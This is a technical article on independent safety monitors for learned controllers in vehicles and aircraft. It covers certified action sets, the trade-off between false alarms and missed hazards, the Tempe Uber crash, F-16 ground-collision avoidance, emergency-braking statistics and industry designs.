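If the test errs on 5% of proposals and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. More proposals raise this chance even if the controller was not trained to defeat the monitor. If the errors are related, the figure for ten proposals can range from 5%, when the test errs on all of them together, to 50%, when its errors never coincide. Replacing a controller that proposes one action with one that proposes ten can therefore raise the risk several times, even though the test is unchanged.

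The remedy is to certify a set of allowed actions before considering any proposal. The set contains only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the sensor data. In the safety filter example, the car is travelling at 15 m/s with a lorry somewhere between 33.75 and 38.75 metres ahead, so the only allowed actions are holding speed and braking. The monitor blocks any acceleration, however many actions the controller proposes.

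Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible controller, the probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action. A controller can carry out an unsafe action only if the set contains one, and some controller could find and choose it. Testing proposals one by one limits the error for each action but not for the whole set, so a controller can retry until an unsafe action passes.

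For a whole journey, the bound is

P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range the monitor allows for, as with the lorry at 32 metres in the example. εₜ is the probability that the monitor miscalculates the set at step t, and η is the probability that the proof about the fallback does not hold. If the monitor calculates the set by a fixed and correct procedure, every εₜ is zero and the bound is Γ + η.

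Γ is a single allowance for the whole journey, which is a large advantage because risks at individual steps add up quickly. With an error probability of one in a million at each step and ten steps a second, the sum reaches 3.6% after an hour. However, the statistics needed to support Γ are more demanding. The bound has no term for the controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller, even during a journey, without a new safety argument.

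#### What the guarantee requires

As in any Simplex design, the controller must reach the actuators only through the monitor. It must not be able to enlarge the set of allowed actions, for instance through a rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence. Letting the controller shrink the set is harmless.

Someone also has to certify the fallback, because the monitor uses it whenever the controller doesn't propose an action from the set. A worse controller does not weaken the guarantee, but it makes the fallback take over more often. In fog, the set may contain little except braking, because no monitor can distinguish situations that produce the same sensor data.

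The hardest requirement is that the estimate of the state must be valid whichever controller is driving. A fixed limit on sensor error meets this requirement. If a lidar is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres, that limit holds whatever path the controller chooses. Conformal calibration, a popular statistical method, may not meet it. Engineers record the estimate's errors over many trips with one controller, then set a margin that contains, for example, 90% of them. A new version of the controller may drive closer to other cars or take bends faster, and the estimate may be less accurate in those situations.

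*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with this by widening the margin to allow for the new controller. Suppose engineers have 1,000 recorded errors and want a margin that covers 90% of future ones. To be 95% confident that it does, they take the 939th smallest error instead of roughly the 900th. They then add M, an upper limit on how much the new controller can increase the error. The difficulty is finding M. It may be possible to calculate for a small adjustment to a simple control law, but for a retrained network with millions of weights, a limit that is certain to hold may be so large that the car can barely move.

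### Measured coverage and proven protection

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of evidence. Terrosi and colleagues measured how often a monitor succeeded against the hazards one controller produced. There was no proof that the monitor would act while the state was still recoverable, and it missed between a quarter and almost half of the crashes. Its coverage depended on the controller because different controllers lead to different crashes. Wan and colleagues assume a monitor that blocks every action from which the fallback could not recover. Such a monitor averts every hazard within its model, however often a controller produces each one.

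Most real monitors provide some protection that is proven and some that can only be measured. For example, the guarantee for Bansal and colleagues' lidar monitor holds only up to 17.71 m/s. If a retrained controller learned to drive at 20 m/s, the proof would no longer apply, and the monitor's success would have to be measured. If the monitor also enforced the speed limit, the new controller could not exceed the speeds that the proof covers. The proof would still not cover a cyclist approaching from the side.

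After each retraining, engineers therefore need to test mainly for hazards the proof doesn't cover, and a wider proof leaves less to test. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a possibly perfect monitor, F × P, has a similar advantage. Engineers have to measure the controller's failure rate, F, again after retraining, but the probability that the monitor is imperfect, P, stays the same.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) applies the same principle to robots at the limits of their performance. Its guarantee comes entirely from a recovery mode, which provably brings the robot back to a reference path at a known rate. The monitor calculates the latest time when switching to that mode would still work, and schedules the switch before then. Until the switch, the main controller's commands go through unaltered. Engineers need to model only the recovery mode accurately, and can change the main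 controller without repeating the proof.

### Controllers that adapt in operation

Some controllers change while running, which leaves no time for a new test. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes one built for a simulated spacecraft. When an actuator develops a fault, such as pushing in the wrong direction, the controller infers this from the craft's motion and adjusts its commands. Within the range of faults used in training, it recovered from 97.8% of such reversals and from 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that did not allow for faults recovered from none.

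A strict monitor can prevent this recovery. While the controller is still adapting, the spacecraft moves in ways that look dangerous, so the monitor switches to a safe mode and stays there, and the controller cannot finish adapting. Shojaei therefore gave the controller a deadline, calibrated by a conformal method. Such methods generally measure recovery times in a set of trials and choose a deadline that a given share of recoveries would meet. The monitor allows time for adaptation and intervenes if the controller fails to recover. Under this rule, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the monitor still caught failures to recover.

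The deadline was measured for one controller and one range of faults. Outside the training range, a retrained version recovered from only 57 to 67% of faults, and four times as much data from within the range made it worse. The deadline may therefore be wrong for faults outside the range used to calibrate it. Waiting is also safe only while the machine remains recoverable, which may be minutes for a spacecraft pointing the wrong way but a fraction of a second for a car approaching a lorry.

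The monitor can also adapt. The learned filter of Huriot and colleagues, for example, widens its margin after each error, which keeps its average error rate near the target even when the controller changes. But it adapts only after making errors, and with their settings, a filter that starts at its target needs about five errors in a row to reach its widest margin. At ten steps a second and 15 m/s, a car would travel 7.5 metres in that time.

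Another option is to restrict how the controller may change. In *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026), a controller may add a new recovery skill only if the updated version still reproduces every protected successful run exactly. This addresses the problem that increased crashes at stage 5, where the updated controller failed in situations the old version had handled. On two test systems, the method added recoveries without losing any of the original controller's successes. The rule saved eight protected conditions but blocked 33 recoveries that the controller could otherwise have gained. It protects only the runs that engineers have recorded, so an update can still change what the controller does in situations it has never encountered.

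## When do checks cause harm or get switched off?

An overcautious monitor can keep a simulated spacecraft from recovering. Unnecessary interventions can also injure people directly, and they give operators a reason to weaken a check or turn it off. They are common even with an accurate monitor, because real hazards are rare.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor tests for a hazard once a second and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm each time. With 3,600 tests an hour, it raises 0.036 false alarms an hour, or about one every 28 hours. If a real hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them, it raises 0.00099 genuine alarms an hour. The share of alarms that are genuine is

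0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.036) ≈ 2.7%.

Somebody who drives for an hour a day would get about one false alarm a month and one genuine alarm every three years.

Catching every hazard instead of 99% would leave the share of alarms that are genuine at 2.7%. The chance of a false alarm would have to fall to about 1 in 3.6 million per test for half of the alarms to be genuine. A better controller makes the share smaller. If retraining reduces hazards to one in 10,000 hours, only about 0.3% of the same monitor's alarms are genuine.

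A driver who assumes that every alarm is false will be right 97% of the time. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. Engineers may respond to false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, adding a condition that suppresses some alarms, or disconnecting the monitor. Such a condition is probably why the warning computer on the Airbus A340 G-VATL ignored a genuine low-fuel warning. Any of these changes brings relief within weeks, but the hazard the monitor would have caught may not occur for years, so the decision can look right for a long time.

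### A check that blanked the pilots' displays

The calculation above spreads false alarms evenly over time, but they may be concentrated in emergencies, when correct readings are most extreme. This happened with the roll-rate check on American Airlines Flight 903 on 12 May 1997. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the aviation regulator, describes the accident. The pilots believed the automatic throttle was holding the Airbus A300 at 210 knots, but it was not engaged. After they levelled off at 16,000 feet, the aircraft slowed to about 170 knots and stalled. It rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously hurt.

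The computers that ran the pilots' main displays also checked the incoming data. When the roll rate passed the limit of 40 degrees per second, they reset themselves to test whether the data were reliable. The displays showed only white diagonal lines for 2 to 3 seconds, and the crew had to rely on standby instruments for attitude, speed and altitude. The first officer said that this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". (Littlewood and Rushby describe the event as the reset of a data bus, whereas the letter describes a reset of the display computers.)

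Airbus told the investigators that nobody had previously reported such a reset during an upset. The check's average false alarm rate must have been tiny, because an airliner in ordinary flight does not roll fast enough to trigger it. But the check was certain to give a false alarm whenever the aircraft really did roll faster than the limit.

The check made the emergency worse but did not start it. NTSB (1997) attributes the accident to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and poor stall recovery. In its letter, the NTSB asked the regulator to require software that would not reset the displays during an upset, and to have airlines warn pilots about the problem in the meantime.

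### Braking for no reason

Automatic emergency braking, the check that most drivers know, produces false alarms. In May 2026, Hyundai announced a recall of up to 421,078 vehicles over this system, according to NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator. Software in the front camera could apply the brakes too early. Hyundai had received 376 reports about the system in 18 months, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). In four of them, a closely following vehicle had hit the Hyundai from behind, and the reports alleged four injuries. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the software was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes. These figures don't show that the system did more harm than good, because they don't include the crashes it prevented.

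Heavy lorries have similar problems. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* covers a recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth lorries whose radar software did not save its settings correctly. The software instead used a default setting that placed the radar too far to the left, so the lorry could brake for a vehicle in the next lane. Paccar, which makes both brands, estimated that only 0.1% of the recalled lorries had the fault, and knew of no injuries. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner and Western Star lorries based on hundreds of reports of false braking, including 24 crashes and one death. These reports do not prove that the braking caused the crashes.

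False alarms can also delay a check across an industry. NHTSA had required automatic emergency braking on new passenger vehicles from 2029, but Land Line reports that the agency has extended the deadline by two years because the technology had progressed less than expected. A similar rule for heavy lorries has stalled, and drivers have told the agency that shadows have set off their brakes.

Unexpected braking can come from the driver-assistance functions rather than a separate check. NHTSA found that these functions, not the emergency braking, had caused Tesla cars to slow by 10 to 20 mph on motorways with nothing ahead. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), complaints increased after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone, but also after publicity about a recall, so it is unclear how much the missing radar contributed. Complaints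 fell after software updates, to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and the agency closed the case.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo XC90, with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what this system computed as the car approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h):

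| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
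| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It relied instead on a typical goal for the new classification. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and that an object classified as "other", which had no goal, would stay still. None of its predictions accounted for her steady walk from left to right towards the car's lane.

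The software never classified her as a pedestrian. A correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from measured movement, and only if the classification stayed the same.

#### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software identified an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it confirmed the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. Uber told investigators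 that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. After it, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to lessen the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

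Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so braking that started 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the car's speed by only about 8 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, the car had about 22 metres left at that point, and stopping in that distance would have required about 8.4 m/s² from the first instant. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If we ignore the time that brakes take to build up force, a stop was just physically possible, but Uber's limits ruled it out.

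#### The checks that were missing

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

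Uber's own braking system did not fully replace the Volvo's and was in some respects worse, since it would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, similarly relied on software in place of the hardware interlocks on earlier models.

This left the operator as the main check. She was streaming a video on her phone, spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car.

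The investigators also cite research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and miss more failures when failures are rare. Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore a warning, but reducing them may not be enough, because people also tend to stop watching a system that hardly ever fails. This makes human monitoring a poor substitute for an automatic check.

### What an independent check could have changed

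A check for missed obstacles, such as the lidar monitor of Bansal and colleagues, might not have helped, because Uber's software did detect an object. A check for inconsistent classifications would have found several changes within three seconds, but engineers would still have had to decide whether the car should brake in response.

A more useful check would have ignored the classification, tracked the object's position from one scan to the next, and had direct control of the brakes. The woman first entered the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, so even a check that reacted only to something entering the lane would have had about 28 metres in which to stop the car. A full stop from the car's speed at that point takes about 21 metres, plus 6 metres if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. A check that also used her sideways movement could have acted earlier.

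Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in a good result. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

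An independent check that could not brake the car would probably have made little difference. An early alert might have made the operator look up, but she had already been neglecting her task for much of the drive. A check also would not have helped if Uber had turned it off, as it did the Volvo's braking, or had applied the same one-second delay to it.

Uber had resolved the technical conflict between the two systems by the time it resumed testing nine months later. It had changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command took priority, so both systems could run together. It had also gradually removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms. However, it now tested at no more than 25 mph, and a car at that speed can stop in about a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph. The software can therefore wait longer for good evidence before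 it has to brake, so removing the delay might still increase false alarms at higher speeds.

### Pricing both kinds of error

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, even though its solution was dangerous. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count does not show how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking. A car that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing may also be in more danger than one that keeps moving, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

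Littlewood and Rushby give a formula that puts a separate price on missed hazards and false alarms:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × P₂).

Here c₁ is the loss from a missed hazard and c₂ is the loss from a false alarm. The first bracket is the earlier bound for a monitored controller, M + F × P, where F is the controller's own failure rate. In the second bracket, P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, G is the rate of false alarms if it has such a fault, and M₂ covers false alarms that come from shared parts.

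A good controller makes F small, which reduces the harm from an imperfect monitor in the first bracket. The second bracket has no such factor, because a faulty monitor can raise false alarms even if the controller never makes a mistake. When a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask for much stronger evidence against false alarms than against missed hazards.

Engineers who have measured a monitor's error rates can use those rates in place of the bounds. The table compares the monitor from the start of this section with a more lenient version, which has a higher threshold and raises one-tenth as many false alarms but reduces coverage to 90%. The figures are invented and cover a million hours of driving. They assume that every missed hazard causes a crash and every false alarm causes a sudden stop.

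| Monitor | Missed hazards | False stops | Crashes if 1 in 10,000 false stops causes one | Crashes if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 36,000 | 14 | 370 |
| Lenient | 100 | 3,600 | 100 | 136 |
| Switched off | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The strict monitor is better if sudden stops are almost harmless, and the lenient one is better if they often cause crashes. Both are better than no monitor, although the strict one would do more harm than good if more than about 1 in 36 false stops caused a crash. If the controller caused only a tenth as many hazards, that limit would fall to about 1 in 360, so a monitor that is worth having today may need a higher threshold or a gentler response once the controller improves.

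The Hyundai recall involved one crash for every 94 reports of false stops. The crash rate per false stop was probably much lower, since drivers are more likely to report a stop that ends in a crash, but the ratio suggests the danger of false stops is worth measuring.

### Milder responses and better evidence

One remedy is to make false alarms less disruptive, as when a fuel monitor only alerts the pilots. A car can warn the driver first and brake later, as the Volvo did in the simulation, though the warning helps only if the driver is paying attention. A driverless car could brake gently at first and then harder as the evidence of a hazard gets stronger. Uber's system did almost the reverse. It suppressed braking when the hazard became urgent and slowed the car only gradually when a collision was unavoidable.

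Another remedy is to require more evidence before intervening. If two sensors must agree, and each raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 tests independently of the other, both raise one on only 1 test in 10 billion. The reduction is much smaller if the same object, such as a metal plate in the road, can trigger both sensors. Requiring agreement also means missing more hazards. If each sensor independently detects 99% of hazards, both detect only 98%, so the share missed doubles. Requiring one sensor to detect the hazard twice avoids the cost of a second sensor, but at 20 m/s every extra second uses up 20 metres of stopping distance.

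Some alarms may need a different design altogether. For Flight 903, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a fault-tolerant data bus as one alternative to the roll-rate limit.

#### Proving that the monitor will not block a correct controller

A monitor can also raise a false alarm because it represents the scene differently from the controller. Suppose a controller plans to pass a parked car with half a metre to spare. The monitor has simpler perception and draws a wider outline around the car, so it classifies the path as blocked and stops a safe manoeuvre.

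Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, propose that the monitor send its map of free space to the controller before the controller plans a path. Let S_C be the space that the controller considers free and S_M the space that the monitor considers free. The controller plans only within the overlap, so

path ⊆ S_C ∩ S_M ⊆ S_M.

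Every path planned this way lies inside the monitor's free space, so it should pass the monitor's check. The exchange does not let the controller override the monitor, because the monitor still checks the path against its own map. A faulty map from the monitor cannot lead a correct controller into an obstacle either, because the overlap of the two free spaces never includes space that the controller has marked as occupied.

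Mehmed and colleagues checked the design with a program that compares a model of the real system, whose parts can fail, with an ideal system that never fails. They used k-induction, a proof in two parts. The first part shows that a property holds in every state the system can reach in its first k − 1 steps. The second shows that whenever the property holds in k successive states, it holds in the next one. An expert needed less than a month to build the model and the proof, and the program verified the properties in seconds.

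The proof assumes that at most one of the three main parts fails at a time, that the part making the final check blocks all output if it fails, and that the maps arrive in time. It does not cover hazards that the monitor misses. One cause of unnecessary braking also remains. If the monitor's map shows a lorry where the road is empty, the controller has to plan around it or stop, even though the monitor never raises an alarm.

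## Where are independent checks in use, and what have they achieved?

The US Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. The system keeps pilots from hitting the ground, but it could easily raise false alarms because fighter pilots also dive at the ground on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

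### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a human as the untrusted controller. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It scans the terrain around the aircraft's present and projected position and predicts the aircraft's path using a model of its performance. According to Edwards AFB, where the system was tested, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

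The height this takes depends mainly on speed and dive angle. If speed V stays constant and the pull is n times the force of gravity, an aircraft in a dive at angle θ loses

height = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)]

before it is level. At 400 knots (206 m/s) and 5 g, that is about 510 metres from a 60-degree dive and 140 metres from a 30-degree one. If we assume that the roll takes 1.5 seconds, during which the aircraft keeps diving, the totals rise to about 780 and 300 metres. An alarm at a fixed height of 780 metres would be late enough for the steep dive but would make low flying impossible.

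The developers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, their second that it not get in the pilot's way, and their third that it prevent collisions. To avoid nuisance activations, it waits until the last moment at which the recovery would still work. A pilot who intends to pull up will normally have done so by then, so if the aircraft is still diving, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Pilots can also override the recovery.

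According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force laboratory flew 103 test flights before the system entered service, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The formula for records with no failures gives an upper limit of about 1 failure in 560 recoveries, with 95% confidence, provided real emergencies resemble the tests.

Sources differ slightly on how many aircraft and pilots the system has saved. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the highest published figure for that aircraft. Neither count is dated, but both are higher than the 10 aircraft and 11 pilots that AFRL reported after a save in July 2020.

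Saves are hard to count partly because someone has to judge what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but not when a disoriented pilot might have recovered a second later. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the system activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite.

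The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of collisions with the ground. Confirming this would require a count of the hazards the system missed as well as its saves. The system is used widely enough to produce evidence. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that it is on all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. The US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

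Auto GCAS protects only against collisions with the ground. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, which are harder to prevent because other aircraft move and a terrain database cannot show where they are. The laboratory has developed a combined system for both hazards and demonstrated it in flight in 2017, but when it described the work, the aircraft still lacked a suitable data link for exchanging positions.

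### Automatic emergency braking

The statistical evidence for automatic emergency braking is far stronger, because researchers can compare crashes between the millions of cars that have it and the millions that do not. Nobody can say which drivers it saved, however, so the evidence for any single event is weaker.

The largest comparisons come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the American regulator share data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined police reports from 16 states with equipment records from nine carmakers. The equipment records cover 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and list each vehicle's features by its identification number.

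The study had no mileage for the cars, so it estimated exposure from a second type of crash. Let S be the number of cars that ran into the back of another vehicle, and C the number that another vehicle hit from behind. Emergency braking should reduce S but leave C unchanged, so C serves as a measure of how much the cars were on the road. The effectiveness is

1 − (S/C for equipped cars) / (S/C for unequipped cars).

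Suppose unequipped cars have 1,000 crashes of each type, and equipped cars strike another vehicle 400 times and are struck 800 times. The ratios are 1 and 0.5, so the effectiveness is 50%. The actual study used logistic regression to adjust for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the model year. It found:

| Rear-end crashes | Reduction with emergency braking | 95% confidence interval |
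|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| With moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| With serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |

For all crashes, the reduction rose from 45.5% in model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in 2021–2023. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness*, an earlier summary of the partnership's work, gives almost the same figures, but it used the same vehicle and crash data, so it does not independently confirm them.

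The narrow intervals cover only sampling error. The choice of comparison crash is a more serious concern, because a car that brakes hard, rightly or by mistake, may be hit from behind more often. That would raise C for equipped cars and make the system look better than it is. If emergency braking increased these crashes by 10%, the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 44% instead of 49%. PARTS defends the comparison with separate work based on vehicle mileage, but the method still uses the main side effect of a false alarm as a measure of traffic exposure, so it cannot show how many crashes unnecessary braking causes.

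The carmakers' records show only whether a car left the factory with the system. Some drivers may have switched it off, so the effect of a working system could be larger than the estimate.

#### Where it works less well

Pedestrian braking achieved much less than the reduction of about 50% for vehicles ahead. Cars equipped with it had 8.5% fewer frontal crashes that injured a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone on a scooter or in a wheelchair. The estimated reduction for serious and fatal injuries was 10.0%, but there were too few crashes for this to be statistically significant. A vehicle ahead is large and usually moves along the same lane, whereas a pedestrian may step into the car's path from the side, so a result for one kind of obstacle can't be assumed to hold for another.

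The results for lane assistance suggest that a check works better when it can act on the controls. Cars that only warned a driver who drifted out of the lane had no significant reduction in crashes where a single vehicle left the road. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. The groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the Tempe crash, where an alert alone would probably have changed little.

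PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for conditions in which emergency braking might work less well. If 20% of the striking cars in all rear-end crashes have the system, but 25% of those in rear-end crashes on snow do, the system may be preventing a smaller share of the crashes on snow. Among 495,253 rear-end striking crashes, equipped cars were overrepresented on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers. Cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in collisions with pedestrians aged 15 to 19.

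These are associations, and the study did not measure effectiveness in each condition. Longer stopping distances would explain the pattern on snow, and a sensor that points straight ahead would explain it on curves. But people who often drive in snow may also be more likely to buy a car with emergency braking. The comparison with other crashes reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The partnership is only partly independent. NHTSA's *PARTS* states that the US Department of Transportation pays for the whole partnership and that MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs the analysis. Each carmaker has one vote, as does the regulator, and they decide by consensus. The published results combine all manufacturers, so readers can't tell whether one company's system prevents far more crashes than another's.

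### What carries over to learned controllers

Both systems monitor human operators. Their record shows that engineers can build a simple fallback, give it authority over the controls and operate it for years with more benefit than harm. The switching logic also applies to learned controllers, because Auto GCAS needs no model of the pilot and would compute the same recovery height for a neural network as for a human flying the same dive.

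The effect sizes measured with human operators do not carry over to learned controllers. Emergency braking halves rear-end crashes among human drivers, who often crash because they are distracted. The driver and the car's radar rarely fail for the same reason, whereas a learned controller and its monitor may share a cause of failure. Terrosi and colleagues found that the monitor's coverage can also fall as the controller improves.

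Emergency braking is also not always a simple check in the strict sense. A short formula may determine when to brake, but many cars use neural networks to find the vehicle or pedestrian in the camera image. Nobody can claim that such a system is possibly perfect, even when its crash record is good.

### Learned controllers with separate checks

Most of the evidence on independent checks for learned controllers comes from developers, who describe where a check sits and what it is supposed to do but seldom report how often it succeeds.

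The X-62A is the example closest to the ground-collision system because it is an F-16, a two-seater that the US Air Force rebuilt for research. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in simulated dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA, the American defence research agency, described these flights in April 2024.

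The check on the X-62A monitors the aircraft's own state, such as its speed and the forces on it, rather than the learned controller's tactics. If a value exceeds a preset limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller and returns the aircraft to its ordinary flight controls. Two pilots on board could also take over, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. It also reported that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. A fixed check made such rapid changes practical. However, a clean record over 21 flights, with two trained pilots watching, is weak evidence about rare failures, and DARPA's account gives no coverage figure for the automatic limits.

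#### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA's driving software, which Mercedes-Benz introduced in its new CLA, has two complete driving systems, an end-to-end learned controller and a conventional modular system with explicit rules. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a trade show in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them, letting the learned system drive when confidence in it is high enough and otherwise switching to the conventional one.

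This lets the second channel replace the whole driving decision. Its independence is harder to judge, because both systems are in the same car and can draw on the same sensors, and a full modular driving system contains learned perception of its own. The evaluator can also fail. If it is overconfident, it would leave the learned system in control when that system is wrong. In the CLA, the human driver also has to supervise.

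Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, gave the CLA five stars in 2025. Its tests cover crash protection and emergency braking, among other things, but do not measure what the conventional driving system adds, because they do not compare the car with and without it.

#### Waymo

In December 2025 Waymo described a large learned model that interprets the scene and generates possible paths for the car. A separate onboard layer validates those paths before the car follows them. The model also produces readable information, such as the objects around the car and the layout of the road, which makes this validation possible.

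A layer that can reject a path helps protect against bad planning when the model has perceived the scene correctly. If the layer relies on the model's list of objects, however, it will miss any object the model missed. Waymo's earlier safety reports also describe independent collision-avoidance systems that scan the road near the car and can slow or stop it if the main system fails to detect an obstacle. The company has a second computer that can stop the car too.

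An independent check covers only the property it was built to check. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A collision check would not prevent this if the road beside the bus were free of obstacles.

#### Mobileye and Zoox

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, builds one model of the surroundings from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar. It also applies its formal driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, to the planned path. To combine conflicting outputs, the company proposes a primary system, a guardian that checks whether the primary's output is acceptable, and a fallback that the car uses if that check fails.

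In this arrangement a dangerous output requires two failures at once. Either the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, or the fallback is wrong and the car uses it because the primary or the guardian has failed. If each part fails on one occasion in 1,000, and independently, the chance of a dangerous output is at most

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

The true figure is higher if the parts tend to fail together, for instance because the guardian shares training data with the primary.

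Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, runs what it calls a collision avoidance system alongside its main driving software. One part applies geometric rules to lidar and radar data to detect anything in the planned path, much like the lidar monitor of Bansal and colleagues. Another part is a learned network that makes short-term predictions in all directions around the vehicle. The system can stop the vehicle if it predicts a collision. The geometric part may be simple enough to analyse fully, unlike the learned part, whose performance can only be measured.

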